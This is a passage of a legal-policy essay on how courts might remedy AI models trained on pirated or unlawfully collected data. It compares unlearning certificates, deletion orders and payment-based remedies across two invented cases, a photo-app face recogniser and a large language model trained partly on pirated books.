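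*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) accepts that auditors generally can't compare a model with a hypothetical retrained one. It instead proposes a statistical test of whether the model's outputs are independent of the information it was supposed to lose. The test could work well for a defined fact about people, such as sex or illness. It would be harder to apply to a thousand novels, because someone would first have to specify what information the novels contributed.

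Thudi and colleagues recommend verifiable computation, which uses cryptography to prove that a certain program ran on certain inputs, so the auditor no longer has to trust the developer's log. However, proving that one file was absent doesn't rule out the same text in another file. If a developer removed the headers from a pirated e-book, the file's digital fingerprint would change, and the developer could train on it and still prove that the original file was absent.

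Simpler checks also have weaknesses. In one proposed check, people plant a hidden marker in their data and later test whether the model still reacts to it. Sarmasarkar and colleagues cite work from 2024 showing that a dishonest developer can cheat such schemes.

### What a certificate could contain

A useful certificate would therefore describe the procedure first and the test results second. Achille and colleagues distinguish a certificate that the data had no effect at all from one that the effect is probably negligible, and a court order should specify which of these it requires. The developer could then submit:

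- fingerprints of the removed files, and an account of how it searched for other copies of the same text
- the model's lineage, including any later models that started from its weights or learned from its outputs
- the program, settings and log of the unlearning run, complete enough for an auditor to repeat it
- the guarantee it claims, with the values of ε and δ and the assumptions behind them, or a plain statement that it claims none
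- results next to the best available comparison model, such as a checkpoint from before the tainted data entered, on tests that both sides fixed in advance
- the same results after brief further training and after compression
- scores on lawful subjects close to the removed material

Mukherjee and Chang would require much of this. Besides dataset lists and lineage records, their "Provenance Packet" includes the scripts needed to rebuild the model. Independent auditors would register their methods before testing. Tests that look for signs of the removed data in the model's behaviour could support the documents but not decide the case, because they have known error rates. Given what Thudi and colleagues found, it is right to give the documents more weight than the tests.

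A small developer could assemble most of these documents cheaply if it kept records from the start, but the guarantee is difficult to provide. *Unlearning in LLMs* still lists guarantees of forgetting among the open problems. A certificate without one only shows that the developer tried a known method that did well on certain tests, which may be enough if the aim is to stop a chatbot from reciting lyrics.

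### Whether removal can undo the wrong

A position paper from April 2026 holds that even perfect unlearning wouldn't clear the developer. Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026), in *Position: No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training*, assume for the sake of argument that the adjusted model gives every possible answer with exactly the probability that a retrained model would. They still think the developer is liable, for four reasons:

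1. Infringement is complete at the moment of copying. A thief who returns the goods may get a lighter sentence but has still committed theft.
2. The weights are a stable file from which a machine can recover the work, so they remain an unlawful copy even if a filter hides it.
3. The developer may also have broken a contract. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an American appeals court enforced a licence against a man who resold telephone listings, even though copyright didn't protect the listings.
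4. The developer keeps its head start. If the worst that can happen is having to delete the data once caught, breaking the law is a sensible business strategy.

The argument about completed acts does establish that the developer did wrong. Judge Alsup reasoned the same way when he held that buying a book later doesn't excuse having pirated it. But a court still has to choose a remedy, and Utsunomiya and colleagues themselves accept that cleaning up afterwards can reduce the damages.

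Their assumption that training on copyrighted work without permission is infringement is also contested. They read Alsup's decision as support because he refused to excuse the pirated library, but he held that the training itself was fair use. The Delaware district court's 2025 ruling against Ross, which the Third Circuit later affirmed, fits their assumption better, although Ross was building a direct competitor to the service it copied from.

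The argument about the weights doesn't fit their own assumption that the adjusted model behaves exactly like a retrained one. Under that assumption, no prompt will extract the novel from it more easily than from a model that was never trained on it. It would be hard to call such a model a copy of the novel, unless someone could recover the text by examining the weights directly. The argument is much stronger against output filters, which leave the weights unchanged.

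Neither unlearning nor retraining removes the head start a company got from improperly obtained data. A company that sold a model trained on that data for two years has already gained revenue and customers, whatever it does to the weights afterwards. Monetary remedies or a temporary ban on sales can address that advantage.

Utsunomiya and colleagues propose that the developer return to a checkpoint from before the disputed data entered training and retrain from there on lawful data. Like unlearning, this happens after the wrong and can't undo it. But it offers better proof than unlearning, because an auditor can see that the new model never depended on the disputed source.

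Mukherjee and Chang are more willing to accept unlearning. They would let "robust and verifiable" unlearning rebut the presumption of taint, but not mere scrubbing of outputs. The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Utsunomiya and colleagues mainly ask whether the developer remains liable for what it did, while Mukherjee and Chang ask whether the model can stay on the market. A court could agree with both by letting the developer keep selling a model once it has proved the removal, and making it pay for the original copying and the head start.

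For now, few developers of large language models could rely on unlearning. The methods with guarantees have worked mostly on small models, and those practical for large models lack guarantees. A developer that wants to show that its model no longer contains or benefits from stolen data will usually have to retrain at least part of the model, unless it kept the data in a separate module from the start.

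## Choosing a remedy: two cases under each test

Few developers can prove that unlearning has worked, so a court will often have to choose between leaving a tainted model in use and ordering an expensive replacement. Courts have no settled test for this choice. The main proposals differ over how much the developer's state of mind should matter and over what to do about people who depend on the model.

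### Wilf-Townsend's weighing

If a judge roughly estimates that most of the model's value came from the unlawful data, Wilf-Townsend thinks deletion is probably appropriate and the judge can usually end the analysis there. If only a little of the value came from that data, the judge should look for another reason to order deletion.

Companies that break the law knowingly or repeatedly have less claim to a proportionate remedy, so a developer's culpability could justify a harsher one. But some developers act in good faith, and they often get datasets from suppliers who describe the contents incompletely or wrongly.

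The judge should also compare the hardship of losing the model with the harm the claimant would suffer if the developer kept it. Wilf-Townsend borrows from cases in which a building extends onto a neighbour's land. If the intrusion is small, removal would be expensive, and the builder didn't know, courts usually let the building stand and make its owner compensate the neighbour. Similarly, under property law, people who mistake someone else's timber for their own and make something out of it can often keep what they made and pay only for the timber.

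A developer would have a similar argument if:

- the unlawful data were a small and not especially valuable part of its dataset
- it had no reason to doubt that the data were lawful
- retraining would be extremely expensive
- the model was unlikely to do the claimant much more harm

The last condition can outweigh the others. If users can get a patient's diagnosis out of a model and nobody can prevent it, the patient has a good case for deletion even if the developer acted in good faith. Close cases should go against the developer, since it broke the law.

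The interests of people outside the lawsuit also count. Deleting a model could disrupt hospitals that rely on it, or protect people whose private information it reveals. One author's loss is tiny compared with the cost of a leading model, but the combined losses of every author in the dataset may not be. Wilf-Townsend thinks class actions are the best way to deal with this.

Finally, the judge should check whether a milder order would work, such as a filter or further training. Wilf-Townsend also suggests a compulsory licence, under which the developer would pay each time the model produced something close enough to the protected work. A court could set the fee above the market price to encourage the developer to find its own way to prevent such outputs. But someone would have to decide whether text that is 80% identical counts, and measure how often the model produces text that does. The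 developer also wouldn't pay for skills the model learned from the work without reproducing recognisable text.

### Graduated remedies and the wrongful improver

Mukherjee and Chang offer courts a scale of remedies:

1. Switch off the tainted component, if the model has separate components, until the developer rebuilds it.
2. Ban the model for as long as lawful development would have taken.
3. Let the developer keep using the model in return for a royalty, and make it pay damages and give up profits for past use.
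4. Impound or destroy the model, in exceptional cases.

Mukherjee and Chang count two kinds of case as exceptional: those where the infringement is wilful and continued, and those where the tainted data is so thoroughly mixed into the model that nobody can remove it. The second describes nearly every large language model trained in the ordinary way, so destruction would stop being exceptional if a court relied on that ground alone. The scale works only because they also tell judges to apply the *eBay* factors, including hardship and the public interest.

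The temporary ban comes from trade secret law, where it is called a head-start injunction. In *Winston Research Corp. v. Minnesota Mining & Manufacturing Co.* (1965), an appeals court upheld a ban that lasted only as long as the defendant would have needed to develop its product independently. For a model, that time may be much shorter than the time needed to get the data lawfully. Suppose pirated books raised a model's test score by 0.5 points, and the developer's models improve by 6 points a year for other reasons. The books saved the developer about a month (0.5 ÷ 6 of a year), even if licensing them would have taken a year. A full-year ban could amount to destruction, because the model might be out of date by the time the ban ended.

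Emma Elder proposes a harsher rule in *Wrongful Improvers as a Guiding Principle* (2022). In property law, someone who knowingly takes another person's property and improves it can lose the improved thing to the original owner, however much value they added. Elder would apply this to companies that build algorithms from any misappropriated consumer data, not just faces or fingerprints. A company would lose its copy of the algorithm and all its intellectual property rights in it.

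Elder's rule suits a company that builds a product almost entirely from data it knows it shouldn't have. It makes much less sense when the data are a small part of the product, because it would be like giving someone an entire ship for one stolen plank. It could also leave the wrongdoer worse off than if it had never broken the law, since a company that lost the rights to its own design might be unable to rebuild the model from lawful data. In *Nix*, by contrast, the Supreme Court wanted the exclusion of evidence to put the police back where they would have been without the misconduct.

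### Lee's case against routine deletion

Christina Lee, a law professor, argues that deleting a model is often the wrong remedy. In a 2025 review for the online journal Jotwell, Margot Kaminski explains Lee's distinction between two uses of deletion. Regulators may order it because of how a company got its data, or because the finished model hurts people. The second use is more like a product recall, which can range from a warning label or a minor repair to a halt in sales with refunds. The EU's AI Act already lets authorities order the recall or withdrawal of AI systems.

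In Lee's view, the FTC's Rite Aid settlement confused unfair use of a technology with unlawful data collection (Frazier and Lee, 2026, *Algorithmic Disgorgement with Christina Lee*). The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had used face recognition unfairly, not that it had collected data unlawfully. Other companies had developed the system, so an order to delete models trained on shoppers' photos probably had very little effect on Rite Aid.

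Lee also objects that deletion assumes the developer would otherwise have had no model. In a draft of *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2025), she points out that a developer with a small amount of tainted data would probably have trained nearly the same model without it. The developer's gain should be measured against that model.

However, courts don't accept every comparison a wrongdoer suggests. Lee's example is an embezzler who takes $100,000 from an employer and uses it to buy land that is soon worth $150,000. The employer may be entitled to the land, even if the embezzler had another $100,000 and could have bought it honestly. By the same reasoning, a developer could compare its model with one trained without the pirated books, but not with one trained on bought copies of them. This would be stricter than inevitable discovery, which might excuse a developer that was already arranging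 to buy the books.

Under the American law of restitution, which deals with unjust gains, someone who innocently benefits from another person's wrong owes much less than the wrongdoer does. Yet deleting a widely used model could shut down every product that innocent companies have built on it. The identities of these companies may be unknown. Lee mentions that software companies sometimes switch a service off briefly to see who complains, which they call a "scream test". A court could hardly use this test on a system that hospitals rely on.

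### Two invented cases

In Case A, a photo storage company spends $200,000 training a face recogniser on 10 million photos. It had told the owners of nine million that it had deleted their photos. The owners of the other million agreed to the training. This is close to what happened at Everalbum. The FTC accused Everalbum of misleading people about face recognition and of keeping the photos of users who had deactivated their accounts, according to EPIC's *FTC Orders Photo App to Delete Algorithms Built on Personal Data* (2021).

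In Case B, a developer spends $100 million training a language model on 10 trillion tokens. An engineer downloaded 0.5% of them, or 50 billion tokens, from a pirate library without checking what the library was. If the average book has 100,000 words, that is about 375,000 books. A year later, the developer's lawyers notice, and the developer buys copies of 70% of the books. Meanwhile, an unrelated company has distilled the model into a smaller one, which hospitals use to summarise patients' records.

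The table applies the four tests to the company that broke the law in each case. The FTC rarely deals with pirated books, but other claimants can ask a court for an order with the same wording as the FTC's.

| Case | Test | Outcome | Reason | Fact that decides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | FTC wording | Delete | The company used the photos to develop the model | The photos were in the training set |
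| A | Derivative evidence, with its exceptions | Delete, but allow retraining on the lawful photos | No exception applies | The company had promised to delete the photos |
| A | Wilf-Townsend's weighing | Delete | The company deceived its users and can cheaply build a replacement | Most of the value probably comes from the kept photos |
| A | EU proportionality | Probably erase | The breach is serious and affects many people | The model still contains personal data |
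| B | FTC wording | Delete | Even one pirated book would be enough | Pirated text was in the training set |
| B | Derivative evidence, with its exceptions | Retrain | The later purchases don't cover the existing model | The developer had no plan to buy the books when it trained |
| B | Wilf-Townsend's weighing | Keep the model, with payment and perhaps a filter | Deletion would cost far more than the developer gained | The books add only a small part of the value |
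| B | EU proportionality | Remove books that people can extract, but probably don't destroy the model | Milder measures may be enough | Someone can extract the books |

### Why the tests agree about the face recogniser

The FTC's wording in the Everalbum order, quoted by the law firm Mintz (2024), plainly covers Case A. Another law firm, Weil, called that order a new application of the "fruit of the poisonous tree" doctrine. Adding the doctrine's criminal-law exceptions wouldn't change the result, because the company can't claim to be remote from its own deception and had no other source for the nine million photos. It also can't easily claim that the photos' owners would have agreed to the training, since it had told them the photos were gone.

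The company should lose under Wilf-Townsend's test, although the test looks harder to apply because 90% of the photos need not supply 90% of the value. A recogniser trained on only the million lawful photos might be almost as accurate. If the other nine million made a large difference, deletion takes away an unlawful gain. If they made little difference, the company can train a nearly equal model on the lawful photos for $200,000 or less. This argument would fail if a replacement were expensive.

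European regulators would probably reach the same result, unless nobody could recover personal data from the recogniser. In that case they might only be able to fine the company for keeping the photos.

Wilf-Townsend cites Jeremy Straub, a critic of deletion who would make such algorithms public instead of destroying them. Publication might suit a weather-prediction model, but in Case A it would give everyone a tool that the company built from people's faces without their agreement.

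### Why the tests split over the language model

The FTC's wording gives the simplest answer in Case B but also the hardest to defend, because the developer would lose a $100 million model whether it had pirated one book or 375,000.

The three exceptions from criminal law do little to help the developer. It can't claim to be remote from a download it made itself, and buying the books later doesn't give the existing model an independent source. Inevitable discovery fails because the developer had no plan to buy the books when it trained the model. A court might let the developer retrain on the copies it has since bought, but that would barely change the model, because it would remove only the 30% of the books it never bought, or about 112,500. Retraining would cost almost $900 for each book removed, while a copy might cost $30.

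A criminal court, however, would probably not exclude evidence over this kind of mistake. Under *Herring*, exclusion requires something worse than isolated carelessness, and an engineer failing to check a website looks much like a clerk failing to update a database. A court that adopted the rule and its three exceptions but ignored *Herring* would treat developers more harshly than it treats the police. The developer could also argue that the training was fair use, as in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, so only the download was wrongful.

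Under Wilf-Townsend's test, the developer keeps the model unless the books are unusually valuable. If ablations suggest that the books supply 1% of the model's value, and the model has earned $200 million in profit, the developer's gain from the books is about $2 million. That is less than the $11.25 million that 375,000 books would have cost at $30 each. Wilf-Townsend notes that claimants can ask for ordinary damages instead when their loss is larger than the wrongdoer's gain.

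A judge who refuses to order deletion may still approve a payment that hurts the developer more than deletion would. If every book qualified for the usual American minimum of $750, the developer would owe about $281 million, nearly three times what it spent on training, though many books wouldn't qualify.

In Europe, a developer would struggle to defend the training. Utsunomiya and colleagues explain that the EU's exception for text and data mining requires lawful access to the source, which a pirate library doesn't provide. A court would still have to decide whether destruction was proportionate. But if researchers could extract a few hundred of the books, a German ban like the one in *GEMA v. OpenAI* would force the developer to license them, remove them or move the model abroad.

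An order in the FTC's usual wording wouldn't bind the unrelated company that made the hospitals' model. Under the attenuation rule, that company could keep the model if it had made reasonable checks and if tests showed that the pirated books contributed little. Mukherjee and Chang would presume that the model was tainted because its maker used distillation, but would let a court adjust the remedy for innocent users. Wilf-Townsend and the German courts would also consider the hospitals' interests. Interrupting patients' care over the books would be wrong, since nobody copied the patients' records.

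### When the developer knew, kept no records, or can remove the data

Suppose executives approved the download knowing the library was illegal. The FTC's wording still leads to the same order, but the developer loses the protection of *Herring* and most of its good arguments under Wilf-Townsend's test. It now resembles a builder who knowingly built across a boundary, and courts are far more willing to order such a builder to tear the building down. Under Elder's rule, the developer would lose the model however little the books contributed. A German court would not let it pay compensation instead of obeying an injunction, though the court would treat a merely careless developer the same way.

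Destroying a model isn't automatically proportionate just because its developer knew the data was improperly obtained. By the formula used earlier for deterring piracy, a developer that saved $11.25 million should face a penalty of that amount divided by its chance of getting caught. If the chance was one in two, $22.5 million is enough. The penalty reaches $100 million, the cost of retraining, only when the chance falls to about 11%. An order to retrain is therefore easier to justify if the executives also hid what they did, because hiding it made them less likely to be caught.

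If the developer kept no records, the result depends largely on who has the burden of proof. Under the derivative evidence rule, the developer couldn't prove any exception and would have to retrain. Under Wilf-Townsend's test, missing records could help the developer, because the claimant usually has to estimate the gain and may be unable to without knowing how the developer used the books. Mukherjee and Chang's penalty for lost records applies only if the developer could foresee a lawsuit, so a company that never kept records might escape it. A court should prevent this by making the developer prove that the books contributed little.

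If the developer can remove the data cheaply, the tests again lead to nearly the same remedy. Suppose the pirated books entered only in the last 2% of training, and the developer saved a checkpoint just before. Repeating that part would cost about $2 million, plus the cost of repeating the later stages of training. The FTC's wording would still require destroying the old model, but losing it would matter much less. The other tests would also support removal, since it is cheap and gives a more certain result than a filter.

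Unlearning wouldn't be an adequate substitute here. Even *PURGE* (2026), which presents a method for making an image classifier forget a whole category, acknowledges that approximate methods lack the formal guarantee regulators may eventually require.

Authors who want their work removed may also act together. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) gives the example of a guild of romance novelists who confer before deciding whether to request removal. A developer that tests removal on randomly chosen books may see almost no damage, but removing every book by the guild's members could leave the model noticeably worse at romance. A court that wants to know how much removal would damage the model should test removing the claimants' own books.

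### Which tests a court could use

| Test | What the court must find out | Who is likely to know | How someone could exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC wording | Whether the developer used any tainted data | The developer | An owner of one book could threaten the whole model to win a large settlement |
| Derivative evidence, with its exceptions | Where the data came from, and what the developer would otherwise have done | The developer | It could write purchase plans it never means to carry out |
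| Wilf-Townsend's weighing | How much the data contributed, what the developer knew, and who would be harmed | The developer, claimants and users each know part of it | The developer could make the model costly to lose before anyone sues |
| EU proportionality | What people can extract, and whether milder measures would work | The developer and outside testers | The developer could suppress whatever the tests look for |

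The FTC's wording is the easiest to apply, but only because a court can ignore every difference between Case A and Case B. In a Jotwell review, Kaminski objects that Wilf-Townsend's test requires someone to put a value on the data, when one advantage of deletion is that nobody has to.

Her objection is weaker in cases like these two, where the court needs only a rough estimate, and stronger where a company has adapted a large, lawful model with a small, specialised dataset. Lee's example is CoCounsel, Thomson Reuters' legal assistant, which combines GPT-4 with further training on more than 30,000 legal questions. If a company had obtained such questions unlawfully, Lee thinks it might be right to assume that the assistant would never have existed. A court could still limit its order to the adapted version, since the original model was not trained on the questions. It would then need to value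 the data only when calculating a payment.

The burden of proof should be shared. The claimant should have to show that the developer used its data and that the use probably mattered. The developer should then have to prove where the data came from, how little it contributed and what removal would cost, because the developer has the records and can run the experiments. Claimants are better placed to show continuing harm. Hospitals should explain how much they depend on a model and how long they would need to replace it, since a developer has an incentive to exaggerate both.

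Wilf-Townsend's test is the best of the four at separating Case A from Case B, but its attention to hardship is also its main weakness. A developer that expects a lawsuit could make deletion look more harmful by spending more on the model, mixing its data together so that removal is expensive, or offering the model free to hospitals. To prevent this, a court should count only the removal costs that a reasonably prepared developer would have faced. It could also protect hospitals with a transition period while making the developer give up what it earned from the data.

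Publishing the weights creates a similar problem. Wilf-Townsend points out that an order against the developer can't reach copies others have downloaded, so deleting its own copy may do little for the claimant. But if publication were a complete defence, a developer could protect itself by releasing every doubtful model. Payment is more useful here because a court can still collect it after publication.

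*PURGE* acknowledges that someone could misuse unlearning to hide a model's origins from investigators. A court should therefore order the developer to preserve the original weights, under seal, before anyone adjusts them. Lawfare, a website about law and national security, warned that strict deletion orders could also encourage developers to move to "algorithm havens" beyond the reach of American courts. Moving abroad would be a drastic response to a proportionate payment, but a developer might well consider it if it could lose a $100 million model over one pirated book.
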